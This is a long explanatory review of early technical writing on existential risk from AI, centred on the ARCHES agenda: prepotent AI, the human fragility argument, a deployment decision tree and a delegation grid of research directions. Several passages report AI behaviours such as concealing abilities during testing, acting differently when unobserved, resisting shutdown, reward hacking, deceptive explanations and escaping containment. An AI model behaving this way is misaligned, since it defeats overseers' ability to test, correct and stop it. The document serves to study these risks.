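# How existential risk from AI was presented to machine learning researchers, 2020–2022, and what came of it

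## Machine learning and existential risk before 2020

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential. Mathematicians, philosophers and futurists had written about machines escaping human control since the mid-twentieth century. But the subject was rare in technical papers on machine learning, the branch of AI behind most of the field's recent progress. Between 2020 and 2022, a few researchers tried to explain the risk to their colleagues in the field's own terms. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) was the earliest and longest of these attempts. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) followed before OpenAI released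 ChatGPT in November 2022.

### How machine learning research works

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called parameters. Researchers train it on examples. They compare the model's output with the output they want and express the error as a single number, called the loss. They then run an algorithm that changes each parameter slightly to reduce the loss. After many repetitions, the model may sort photographs or transcribe speech well, although nobody wrote the rules it uses.

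Most current models are neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of simple units. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) dates the surge in neural networks to 2012, when better hardware made it practical to train large ones. For some years developers trained a separate model for each task. With language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, developers instead train one model on a huge body of writing and then adapt it with a little further training or just written instructions.

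Researchers compare models using benchmarks, standard tests on which anyone can report a score. Games served this purpose well in the 2010s. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that progress in games is easy to measure because Atari games have scores and board games have winners. They added that a score can be a poor stand-in for what people want. Common measures of translation and image quality give degenerate results when developers optimize a system for them directly. Many benchmarks track what authors in this area call general capabilities, meaning a model's abilities on ordinary tasks, such as accuracy, reasoning and planning.

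Games also suit reinforcement learning, in which the model is an agent that takes an action at each step and receives an observation and a number, called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that links what it has observed to what it does next, so that it collects more reward over time. Games come with a reward built in. No such number exists for answering email or running a business, and a designer who writes one may reward the wrong thing.

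Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids this problem by basing the reward on people's judgments. People rate or compare samples of the agent's behavior, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The agent then learns from the reward model's scores, so people don't have to rate every action.

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, of which NeurIPS is among the largest. Authors submit a short paper, several anonymous reviewers judge whether it is new, correct and significant, and a senior reviewer recommends a decision. The best-known conferences reject roughly three submissions in four. Universities and companies give heavy weight to accepted papers and their citations when hiring. A reviewer with a few hours can check a higher score on a familiar benchmark much more easily than an argument about machines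 that nobody has built.

### Existential risk, safety and alignment

The usual definition of existential risk includes both extinction and outcomes such as a permanent worldwide tyranny, which would close off most of what humanity might have become. Critch and Krueger considered only extinction, reasoning that it is more concrete and that people broadly agree that the survival of the species matters. They use the term "existential safety" for preventing human extinction by AI.

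"AI safety" had no settled meaning. The guide *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses the term only for the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Critch and Krueger used it for harm of any size and treated existential safety as a distinct concern. They held that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's existence, but that work on those systems could still matter. A method that stops self-driving cars from killing people might carry over to far more powerful systems, or it might fail to and leave everyone with a false sense of security. They saw the question of which methods will generalize as an important source of research problems.

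Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what a person, an institution or humanity as a whole wants. A translation program that earns high scores with clumsy sentences is slightly misaligned, so a paper about alignment is not necessarily about extinction.

### Five research agendas, 2014–2018

By 2014 the worry that AI could cause human extinction had a long history outside machine learning. Burden and his co-authors trace it back to I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". They follow it through Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 of the possible "physical extinction of the human race", to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and blocks anyone who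 tries to interfere, because interference would mean fewer paperclips.

Researchers then began to break the worry into technical problems. On 23 December 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, released the earliest of the five agendas that Critch and Krueger reviewed, with a post titled *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to state beneficial goals formally, and how to keep the agent cooperative while its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. Most of their open problems belong to logic, probability and decision theory. They drew an analogy with computer chess. Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the full tree of possible moves. No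 real program can do that, but programmers can use the ideal to see what their shortcuts should approximate.

Soares and Fallenstein were fairly direct about the stakes. They argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligent agent would by default have a reason to take the resources humanity uses, and to deceive or resist the people who might correct it. They wrote of "catastrophic damage" but did not explicitly mention extinction.

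MIRI's second agenda is much closer to machine learning. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, listed eight problems, one of which was how a model could notice that its training data don't settle the right answer. They illustrated it with an old parable about a network that the US Army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network performed remarkably well, but researchers then saw that every picture of a Soviet tank had been taken on a sunny day and every picture of an American one on a cloudy day, so it had only learned to measure brightness. Another problem, "mild optimization", was how to design a system that stops once it has done a task well enough, instead of using every available resource for a slightly better result. Taylor and colleagues drew openly on Bostrom's book and referred to the "risk of catastrophe",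 but they too did not mention extinction.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, covered a much wider range of topics, from unemployment and the legal liability of carmakers to the control of superintelligent machines. Their article, which first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015, was the basis of an open letter that drew more than 8,000 signatures. To defend its long-term half, they argued that the chance of very capable AI need only be non-negligible to justify a modest investment in research, just as homeowners buy insurance without expecting a fire. Their closest reference to extinction was a line from a Stanford study about systems that "would threaten humanity". Just before it, they quoted another expert panel, which reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion.

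Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set the extreme scenarios aside on purpose. Their subject was accidents, and they returned again and again to a robot that cleans offices:

- It might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way (a negative side effect).
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision (reward hacking).
- It should check with people before it throws out a stray phone, but it cannot ask about everything (scalable oversight).
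- It should try out mopping strategies, though never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- Habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments on these problems that a researcher could start at once. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios", meaning superintelligence, to discuss accidents productively, and they thought that invoking them could make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise. The approach won readers even among people with longer-term worries. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, which defines AI safety narrowly, takes its list of problems from their work, which it calls a "landmark paper".

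The last of the five, by Leike and colleagues, is a plan for making agents behave as their users intend. It uses reward modeling, in which, as in RLHF, one model learns what the user wants and an agent learns how to achieve it. The plan assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough from feedback, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. The second assumption has exceptions. Taylor and colleagues had already described a program that writes novels and can easily plagiarize, while its human judge struggles to detect the plagiarism. Leike and colleagues hoped to extend human judgment by having agents from one round of training help people evaluate agents in the next, but they said that success was not guaranteed.

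They considered only one agent and one user, and left open whose preferences should count. Their list of possible failures includes an agent that resists its off switch and one that escapes containment, both familiar from the literature on superintelligence. Yet Critch and Krueger found no discussion of existential or global catastrophic risk in the paper. Over four years, the intended beneficiary of an aligned system had changed from humanity, in the first MIRI agenda, to the system's "operators" in the second and a single user in the third of these alignment papers.

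### Four explanations for the silence

Critch and Krueger opened ARCHES by stating that existential risk from AI was "not a topic explicitly discussed at length in any technical research agenda" they knew of. The statement is correct for these five agendas, partly because it is qualified by "explicitly" and "at length". A reader who knew Bostrom's book would have understood what Soares and Fallenstein meant by catastrophic damage, but other readers could have thought they meant a very bad industrial accident. The statement would be false of writing on AI in general, and Critch and Krueger acknowledged a large body of thinking on the subject, much of it informal or non-technical. They also chose the five agendas themselves, and could have missed one that did discuss existential risk explicitly and at length.

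Critch had co-written MIRI's 2016 agenda, and Krueger had co-written the 2018 paper on reward modeling. Both agendas left existential risk largely unstated.

They suggested four historical reasons for the gap:

1. Existential safety involves a great many people, present and future, which makes it a difficult objective for any single researcher.
2. Computer scientists had no culture of assessing in print the harm that new technology might do, a complaint behind a 2018 proposal to reform peer review.
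3. Most work that bears on extinction also bears on smaller problems of safety and ethics, and authors reach for the smaller ones because they are concrete.
4. The idea first became popular through science fiction, and sensational press coverage put some academics off.

Critch and Krueger offered these reasons as possibilities and did not test them. The agendas support the third most strongly, since Amodei and colleagues came close to adopting it as a policy. They also give some support to the fourth, since Amodei and colleagues cited critics who found talk of superintelligence imprecise, and Russell and colleagues felt obliged to deny that their program was "anti-AI". The second may explain the field as a whole, but it explains little about these papers, which discuss possible harm at length. The agendas give hardly any evidence for or against the first. Leike and colleagues left out the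 conflicting wishes of many people, but they did so to simplify the alignment problem and gave no view on extinction.

Critch and Krueger welcomed the fact that the same research could serve both purposes, because it gave people with different worries a reason to collaborate. Mentioning extinction still matters, because a researcher who has only the cleaning robot in mind has little reason to check whether a method that works on present systems would fail on much more capable ones. Taylor and colleagues called such solutions unsatisfactory if the failure was predictable.

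However, nobody could run experiments on a system that did not exist. One commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the 2014 paper, doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced machine intelligence, and expected safety and capability to develop together. The commenter had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares and Fallenstein had argued that waiting was riskier, because people might then have to work out all the relevant theory at the last minute. Neither position gave a doctoral student something to submit by the next conference deadline. Amodei and colleagues had shown how to turn accident risks into publishable research, but they left out existential risk. Researchers writing from 2020 onward wanted to include it, so they had to work out how to turn a risk from systems that did not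 yet exist into work that a machine learning researcher could do and publish.

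## 2020: How ARCHES said AI could cause human extinction

Andrew Critch and David Krueger published ARCHES in mid-2020. Critch was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Krueger was at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They first use definitions, analogies and hypothetical cases to explain how AI could cause human extinction. Most of the paper's more than 100 pages then describe 29 research directions.

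ARCHES is meant for AI researchers at any level who already had some interest in existential safety. It aims to help people who were already concerned start thinking about the problem technically. It does not try to show that AI is likely to cause extinction, or that preventing extinction should outrank every other ethical aim. It contains a good deal about how extinction might happen and very little about how probable it is.

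ARCHES gave some reasons to take the subject seriously. Nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries. Under Laplace's law of succession, an event that has not occurred in *n* trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of occurring in the next one, so the chance of a natural extinction in the coming century is 1/102, or just under 1%. Critch and Krueger inferred that if humans do die out this century, human activity will almost certainly be the cause. The calculation isn't specific to AI, which they listed alongside bioterrorism, climate change and nuclear winter. For AI, they cited a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues of researchers who had published at NeurIPS. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run result, such as extinction.

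### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger wanted a concept that would stay useful whatever form AI took. By an "AI system" they meant any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or have the same maker. All the trading programs on a stock exchange could count as one system. They called a system "prepotent" if its deployment would meet two conditions:

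- It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, farming and industry included.
- No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every one of them agreed that they should.

People might be able to steer a prepotent system that they cannot switch off, because redirecting the transformation does not count as stopping it.

The first condition roughly matches "transformative AI", a term from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. A transformative technology that people can still shut down is not prepotent. Prepotence also differs from superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger avoided that term because an AI might threaten humanity with superhuman ability in only a few fields. They also thought Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence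 would be unstoppable assume it behaves roughly like a rational agent, and they didn't want their own case to depend on that assumption.

CHAI's 2020 announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"*, describes prepotence as weaker than superintelligence, likely to come earlier, and enough to pose an "arguably inevitable" threat. Critch and Krueger did not argue that the threat was inevitable. It is fair to call the abilities involved weaker, but the second condition, that humans cannot stop the system, is demanding. It also depends on people as much as on machines, because software that could be stopped in a world with working governments might be prepotent in one that has just fought a nuclear war.

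ARCHES named three capabilities that might each be enough to make an AI prepotent. The first is technological autonomy, the ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers at new research. An AI with that ability might build prepotent systems, or expand its own operations until humans could no more resist it than other animals can resist human industry. The second is replication speed. A virus can destroy a far more intelligent host because it only has to copy itself faster than the immune system can respond. The third is social acumen, the ability to talk nations into giving up control of their resources. Critch and Krueger cited the Holocaust, which they attributed in large part to the words of one person at a time of geopolitical unrest.

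The virus is the most useful of these comparisons because it shows that a narrow ability can defeat a general one. The example of Hitler is weaker. He had a party and then a state behind him, and other countries eventually defeated him, so his case shows how much harm persuasion can set off, but not that it can make anything unstoppable. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report for the view that current systems still cannot cause humanity to lose control, but adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously.

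### Misalignment and the order of events

Prepotent AI could in principle be good for people. Critch and Krueger called it misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI, only if deploying it would create conditions in which the human species could not survive. With this threshold, they did not have to define what humanity as a whole wants, but "misaligned" became much narrower than usual because it excluded a system that kept everyone alive in permanent captivity.

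ARCHES also sets aside the case in which an AI leads to human extinction even though people have the means to prevent it at every point and never use them. Such an AI would not be MPAI, because survival was possible throughout.

A "deployment event" happens either when someone deploys a system of a given kind or when a system already in use becomes one. A company could therefore release a harmless product that turns prepotent years later. Every MPAI is prepotent and every prepotent AI is transformative, so the events can only come in one order, although two or all three may coincide:

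| Event | What people can still do afterward |
|---|---|
| Deployment of transformative AI | Perhaps stop or reverse the change |
| Deployment of prepotent AI | Perhaps redirect the change, but not stop it |
| Deployment of MPAI | Nothing that would prevent extinction |

### The human fragility argument

Why should an unstoppable AI be deadly? Critch and Krueger answered with what they called the human fragility argument, which has four premises:

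1. Humans can survive only within narrow physical limits. They need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and tolerable temperature, pressure and radiation, and they need air and water free of many poisons.
2. Machines can operate in a much wider range of conditions, including under the ocean, in space and on Mars.
3. Prepotent AI would, by definition, change the Earth on a global scale, and humans could not stop it.
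4. Many kinds of change, if they continued for long enough, would break at least one of the conditions for human life.

Critch and Krueger concluded that deploying a prepotent system without any effort to make it safe would probably leave the Earth unsurvivable for humans. That outcome can be likely even if each route to it is unlikely. For illustration, if human life depended on 20 independent conditions and the system had a 5% chance of breaking each one, the chance that it would break at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real conditions are not independent, and they offered no numbers of their own.

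The weakest step in ARCHES is the one from all possible systems to the system that somebody would actually build. ARCHES argues that an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI would most likely be unsurvivable, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of this kind of argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, a draw from it will probably be an X, absent any strong reason to expect a Y. Developers' selection of AI systems provides such a reason, which is missing in the planet example because nobody selects planets for human comfort. Developers test their systems, sell them to people and mostly want to stay alive themselves. Their systems also start work on a planet that already supports human life.

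Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argued against a related claim, that AI systems will scheme against people because schemers could have a wide variety of goals. Their essay is about deception, so it does not refute the fragility argument. But both arguments have the same gap, because a large number of bad possibilities matters only if the process that selects among all the possibilities does not favor the good ones.

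Critch and Krueger wrote that the danger depends on the distribution from which the system comes, which depends in turn on how much coordinated effort people put into safety. They thought that effort might be enough if the whole research community took up the problem. They mentioned two bodies of research that point in opposite directions. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" implies that complex, tightly coupled systems will fail catastrophically sooner or later, while studies of highly reliable organizations describe people who ran hazardous systems for decades without an incident. They said that how much care would suffice for prepotent AI was beyond the scope of their work. Their conclusion therefore applies strictly only to a system that nobody has tried to make safe, and hardly any real developer would deploy one.

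The argument is more convincing without the random planet. Humans have already altered the atmosphere by accident while pursuing ordinary aims. Elsewhere in ARCHES, Critch and Krueger cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which governments banned CFCs 14 years after scientists discovered the damage these chemicals do to the ozone layer. With prepotent AI, people could notice a threatening side effect like this and be unable to prevent further damage, and machines that need neither ozone nor oxygen would have no reason of their own to stop. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) gives a similar argument about powerful optimization, also based on people's dependence on their bodies and environment. It adds that an agent in the real world would have many ways around any restrictions on its actions. But that argument assumes an agent with a goal, the sort of assumption Critch and Krueger wanted to avoid.

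### How fragile are humans?

The first premise is also open to question. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025) described a project at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, that began from the opposite hypothesis, that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to kill them all. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician worked through three threats.

ARCHES judged that detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could kill nearly everyone, but someone or something would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse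 gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth to live.

In his Scientific American essay, Vermeer concluded that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. He argued that an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed.

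The nuclear and pathogen results count against a loose reading of the fragility argument, in which any sufficiently large disruption kills everyone, since most disasters leave some people alive. The greenhouse gas result supports the argument, because it describes a fairly modest amount of industrial chemistry creating conditions that humans could not adapt to. RAND's finding about accidents is harder to apply to the argument. RAND's hypothetical AI has to evade international monitoring and work against people who can still intervene, whereas the fragility argument assumes that people no longer can. If nobody could shut down the factories, it would be easier to imagine an accidental release large enough to kill everyone.

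The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes, RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, replied that humanity could lose control to AI more easily than it could be driven extinct, and that an AI in control could then cause extinction by any means and over any timespan. Its example is the Dutch surrender in 1940, after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people. The reply makes the first two events in the table easier to picture. It does less to show that extinction would follow, since the Observatory claims only that an AI in control could kill everyone if it aimed to.

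### Five ways to deploy an unsurvivable system

Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, so an MPAI deployment would usually involve some mistake. Critch and Krueger sorted the possibilities with a decision tree built around the developers, because developers were their readers. The user of the tree starts at the top and stops at the first description that fits:

- Type 1a, uncoordinated development: no single team was primarily responsible. One group deploys a system that manages machine learning experiments online and lacks some key ability. Another group releases an open-source algorithm, which the first group's system finds and uses to gain that ability.
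- Type 1b, unrecognized prepotence: one team was responsible but failed to see that its system was prepotent or would become so. The system might, for example, have shown less than its full abilities during testing.
- Type 1c, unrecognized misalignment: the team knew that the system was prepotent and hoped to change the world permanently for the better, but overestimated how well they had aligned it.
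- Type 1d, involuntary deployment: the team knew that the system was dangerous and was studying it behind security measures, but hackers stole the code and ran it.
- Type 1e, voluntary deployment: the developers allowed it. A military might do so in the misguided hope of controlling the system and using it to threaten an enemy.

Every possible MPAI deployment fits somewhere, because the last type covers whatever the first four miss. Critch later reused this design for a wider range of harms in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which warned that completeness alone is easy to achieve. For example, sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case. The ARCHES tree is more useful because each type calls for a different remedy. Better security helps against hackers but not when a team has misjudged its own system.

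Type 1b also makes misalignment more likely, because a team that underestimates its system's power will have done its safety work on false assumptions. A system can conceal its abilities without planning to deceive anyone. Critch and Krueger noted that a selection process might favor systems that obscure the abilities people consider dangerous. For example, developers who discard every model that does something alarming could end up with models that do such things only when unobserved.

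Type 1d includes a case in which the technology itself doesn't change. A war could weaken humanity so much that people could no longer survive the effects of a technology they had been coping with, and that technology would then become MPAI.

To prevent type 1a, Critch and Krueger called for trusted assessments of whether publicly available algorithms and hardware could be combined into something humanity could not survive. Without such assessments, they wrote, the world could accumulate "AI pollution". A reader in a LessWrong discussion, *AI research considerations for human existential safety*, asked whether anyone could make such an assessment without knowing how to build the dangerous system. An assessor who could recognize the dangerous combination would already know much of how to build it, and publishing the assessment might reveal the rest.

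### Four social conditions

Critch and Krueger listed four kinds of social conditions that make these failures more likely. They did not claim that the list was complete.

In an unsafe development race (type 2a), two teams compete for the wealth or power that a successful system would bring, and each diverts effort from safety to stay ahead. Haste makes nearly every failure in the tree more likely. Teams are less careful in checking what their system can do and whether it is aligned, and they have less time to secure it. If one team is a military or terrorist organization, it might deliberately deploy a dangerous system to overthrow its rival.

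In economic displacement (type 2b), most people would have nothing left to trade, and so no economic power to bid for humanity's survival. Human enfeeblement (type 2c) is a loss of physical or mental strength after people hand most of their work to machines. Weakened institutions might then mismanage hazardous technology inherited from more capable generations. Critch and Krueger suggested tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy and similar measures to detect a decline. They admitted that it was hard to draw clear policy advice from research on how technology affects health, because most of it was observational.

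In the last condition, impaired discourse (type 2d), researchers stop discussing existential safety productively. This could happen after too many false alarms, or because the topic had become attached to a political party, as climate change has in the United States. Fear of spreading dangerous information or the topic's association with science fiction could have the same effect. Critch and Krueger proposed no technical research for this condition, but thought social science might help.

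### An economy without people

The most developed example in ARCHES shows how a social condition can become a deployment failure. In it, idealistic people set up autonomous corporations, companies that run without human staff, to make finance or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. The new companies outcompete human institutions and replace them. Others move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the rest with raw materials. Eventually some group of these companies can sustain and expand an economy with no human participation. Humans then have nothing the companies need, so they lose the leverage that trade had given them.

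Critch and Krueger held that such an economy could be prepotent as a whole, even if no single company in it was. By the fragility argument, its resource use and waste would endanger people by default, unless the leading companies coordinated to provide something like welfare and environmental protection for reasons unrelated to what humans produce. The decision tree classifies this case as type 1a at the first question, because many developers built the companies and none was responsible for the economy. It would remain type 1a even if some of them had foreseen the danger, because none had the job of preventing it. If one firm had built and run the entire economy, the next question would be whether that firm had recognized the system's prepotence.

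The step from lost trade leverage to prepotence is questionable, because governments can also pass laws, seize property, cut off electricity and send in soldiers. The definition of prepotence requires that even a unanimous humanity could not stop the machines. In 2023 Critch and Russell told a longer version of the story that partly fills this gap. Competition forces companies to automate, and people come to rely on the automated companies for their basic needs, so shutting them down would cause terrible hardship. Yet in the best of their endings humanity does shut them down, and decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine follow. An economy that people can still stop, even with those consequences, is not prepotent. It is closer to the case in which people could save themselves but might fail to, which ARCHES set aside and later work on the gradual loss of human influence took up.

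On a Future of Life Institute podcast in September 2020, Critch said existential risk was most likely to come from this general kind of problem, side effects among many AI systems and their owners that no company has a commercial reason to prevent. According to the Alignment Newsletter, he argued that without good coordination such systems would move the world in a "random" direction, and so out of the narrow range of conditions in which humans can live. Rohin Shah, the newsletter's author, was less convinced than Critch, because regulators and national security agencies already try to prevent such outcomes, especially any that could plausibly cause extinction. Shah's objection is strongest for the early stages, while officials still have the means to act. The danger depends on their failing to act in that period, and the example of the autonomous corporations does not establish how likely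 that is.

### What they left out

Critch and Krueger excluded weapons and other hazardous technologies that people might develop with AI's help. For example, a terrorist group could cause extinction with a pathogen designed using an AI model, but the decision tree does not cover this case because it involves no prepotent AI. They thought similar principles of safe and ethical oversight could address such risks, but their research directions do not explicitly cover these risks.

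They also left out bad futures in which humans survive, such as permanent stagnation or a technologically advanced civilization that is flawed beyond repair. They wanted to avoid a debate over how bad a future must be to count as "existential", and they thought readers would not expect the word to cover these futures. They did not settle what counts as human. If digital copies of people's minds outlived the last biological person, readers could disagree about whether humanity had gone extinct. The two researchers suspected the answer would make little difference to most safety work that anyone could do in 2020.

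## 2020: What ARCHES asked researchers to work on

Critch and Krueger deliberately chose the 29 research directions in ARCHES from different parts of AI research and did not rank them. Many were already active fields that companies would pursue for their own reasons. None was guaranteed to improve existential safety, and most could do harm if people applied the results carelessly. They wrote that leaving out every direction with possible bad side effects would have produced "a very empty document".

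### The delegation grid

ARCHES arranges its research directions in a grid. The rows are kinds of delegation, in which humans hand tasks to AI systems, and the columns are abilities humans need for delegation to go well. Critch and Krueger preferred the term "delegation" to "alignment" because "alignment" becomes ambiguous when several systems serve several people. It could mean that each system suits its own user or that all the systems together suit everyone.

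Each row's name gives the number of humans, then the number of AI systems. A "single" human can be an institution organized well enough for a system to treat it as one person. AI systems count as "multi" if each has fast internal connections but only slow connections to the others.

The columns are comprehension, instruction and control. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to tell it what to do, whether through code, data or typed commands. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of the situation when the first two fail, for instance by shutting the system down. Critch and Krueger kept control separate from instruction because a shutdown, even if it counts as an instruction, has to override all the others. They compare this to a chief executive who needs to know how her employee works and how to explain what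 she wants, but also needs to be able to cancel his access to the building.

The numbers in the table are those of the research directions:

| Delegation | Comprehension | Instruction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 1–5 | 6–8 | 9–12 |
| Single/multi | 13–16 | 17–20 | none |
| Multi/single | 21 | 22–24 | 25 |
| Multi/multi | 26 | 27 | 28–29 |

The single/single row is the longest:

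- Comprehension covers transparency and explainability (1), confidence reports that match how often a system is right (2), mathematical proofs that a system meets a specification (3), AI that helps people deliberate (4), and models of decision-makers with limited computing power (5).
- Instruction covers learning people's preferences (6), inferring their beliefs (7), and modeling how they think, including their memory and attention (8).
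- Control covers safe shutdown and handoff (9), corrigibility, which means cooperating with people's attempts to correct or switch off a system (10), deference to human decisions (11), and game theory for players who can read each other's source code (12).

The single/multi directions include rigorous models of how several systems coordinate on one goal (13), training in which AI systems help people oversee other AI systems (17), and self-indication uncertainty (20), which the two researchers suggested testing as a route to corrigibility. The multi/single directions, for people who share one system, include modeling how committees deliberate (22), moderating disagreements about facts (23), resolving disagreements about plans (24) and sharing control over what the system executes (25). The multi/multi directions include criteria for overseeing systems' capacity (26), protection against people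 who would retrain or reprogram a system (28), and stable arrangements that leave humans enough control (29).

### From simple cells to complex ones

Critch and Krueger expected discoveries in the top left of the table to help with problems further down and to the right. A good account of how one person can delegate to one system should help with delegation to several systems or by several people, and progress on either of those should help with the multi/multi case. Within a row, understanding a system makes it easier to instruct, and understanding and instructing it both make it easier to control. When a direction would help in several cells, they placed it in the earliest one, which partly explains why 12 of the 29 directions are in the top row.

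This helps only partly. A method that makes a system defer to its owner doesn't specify what the system should do when two owners disagree, and Alice may still need a way to lock Bob out even if she understands him perfectly.

Critch and Krueger distinguished the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment, because deploying a discovery can undo the good it does. If researchers find a very good way for one person to direct one powerful system, and companies sell it to many customers, there will soon be many people and many systems interacting in ways that nobody has studied. The same discovery can help scientists who study the harder cells, but it can also make the world more dangerous if companies release it too early. People usually learn from premature releases, but nobody would be alive to learn from one that caused human extinction.

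ARCHES also warned that all single/single research could worsen two of the social conditions on its list, development races and human enfeeblement. The research could also create a false sense of security, because "just turn it off" works for a simple machine but not for one that runs a country's food distribution or acts to prevent its own shutdown.

### Direction 1: transparency and explainability

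Transparency lets people inspect a system's inner workings, and explainability lets them learn what would have changed its decision. Critch and Krueger compared both to the tax records that businesses must keep, which make it harder to spend company money on crime.

Intuition about other people is a poor guide to how machines behave. Critch and Krueger cited a 2017 experiment by Su and colleagues on a network that classified small images with 86% accuracy. Changing one pixel per image was enough to make the network misclassify about 68% of them, with an average confidence of 73% in the wrong answers. In the same year, Athalye and colleagues made a toy turtle that a standard classifier labeled a rifle from almost every angle.

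In the motivating scenario, a team about to deploy a powerful system should understand it well enough to rule out that it is both prepotent and misaligned. Once the system is running, it may act too fast for anyone to check each decision, so the team needs to predict its behavior beforehand. Better tools would reduce the risks of unrecognized prepotence (type 1b) and unrecognized misalignment (type 1c). They might also reduce the risk of involuntary deployment (type 1d) by letting a laboratory inspect any AI in its own security software.

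Researchers had already built tools that visualize what happens inside a neural network, and others that approximate a decision combining thousands of variables by finding the few input features that mattered most to it. Hendricks and colleagues (2016) generated explanations in ordinary language, but these were after-the-fact rationalizations that did not always match how the system had reached its decision. Critch and Krueger considered this a critical flaw, because developers who reward explanations for being convincing train the system to deceive people whenever it has made a mistake. They wanted explanations to "inform human users, never to appease or convince them".

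ARCHES includes a "consideration of side effects" for every research direction, and here it warns that engineers with better tools can build more complex systems. If the tools then stop working on systems close to prepotence, people will reach that point sooner and be unable to check what they have built.

Other directions have different side effects. If researchers publish every formal test of safety, developers may learn to pass the tests without making their systems safe, so Critch and Krueger wanted assessors to keep some tests private. Research on inferring beliefs might remove one of the main barriers to prepotence by letting a system absorb the knowledge on the internet. Language models have since absorbed much of that knowledge, but people can still switch them off, so other barriers remain.

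### Direction 6: preference learning

Preference learning is the task of getting a system to work out what someone wants and behave accordingly. For example, a chief executive who asks an employee to raise profits expects the employee to infer, without being told, that he mustn't hack a competitor's bank account.

Critch and Krueger's scenario uses Bostrom's paperclip machine. The factory's owner doesn't want the machine to turn everything within reach into paperclips, but will replace it if it makes none, so it has to balance literal obedience against independent judgment. They hoped research on this balance would lower the risk of unrecognized misalignment, because nobody knows how to express humanity's survival and well-being as a score.

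Systems trained to maximize a score that people had specified were already behaving in unintended ways. One system, trained to maximize its points in a boat-racing game, drove in circles collecting them and never finished the race. An alternative is to have the system treat a person's preferences as unknown and estimate them. In "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", introduced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, the system tries to learn and serve a person's objective, using the person's actions as evidence, and both sides know that it is doing so. Milli and Dragan (2019) found that robots were more robust when they took people's behavior literally than when they assumed that people were trying to teach them, even when people really were teaching.

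The mathematics shows why the task is hard. Critch and Krueger wrote a person's behavior *b* as a function *B* of their preferences *p*:

*B*(*p*) = *b*

The system has to infer *p* from *b*. But *B* also depends on the person's beliefs, memory, attention and planning, so a system with the wrong *B* will arrive at the wrong *p*. For example, if two law students fail the same exam, the one who reads slowly and has a poor memory probably wanted to pass, while the one who reads fast and has a superb memory may not have cared. An observer who ignores their abilities would draw the same conclusion about both students' motives.

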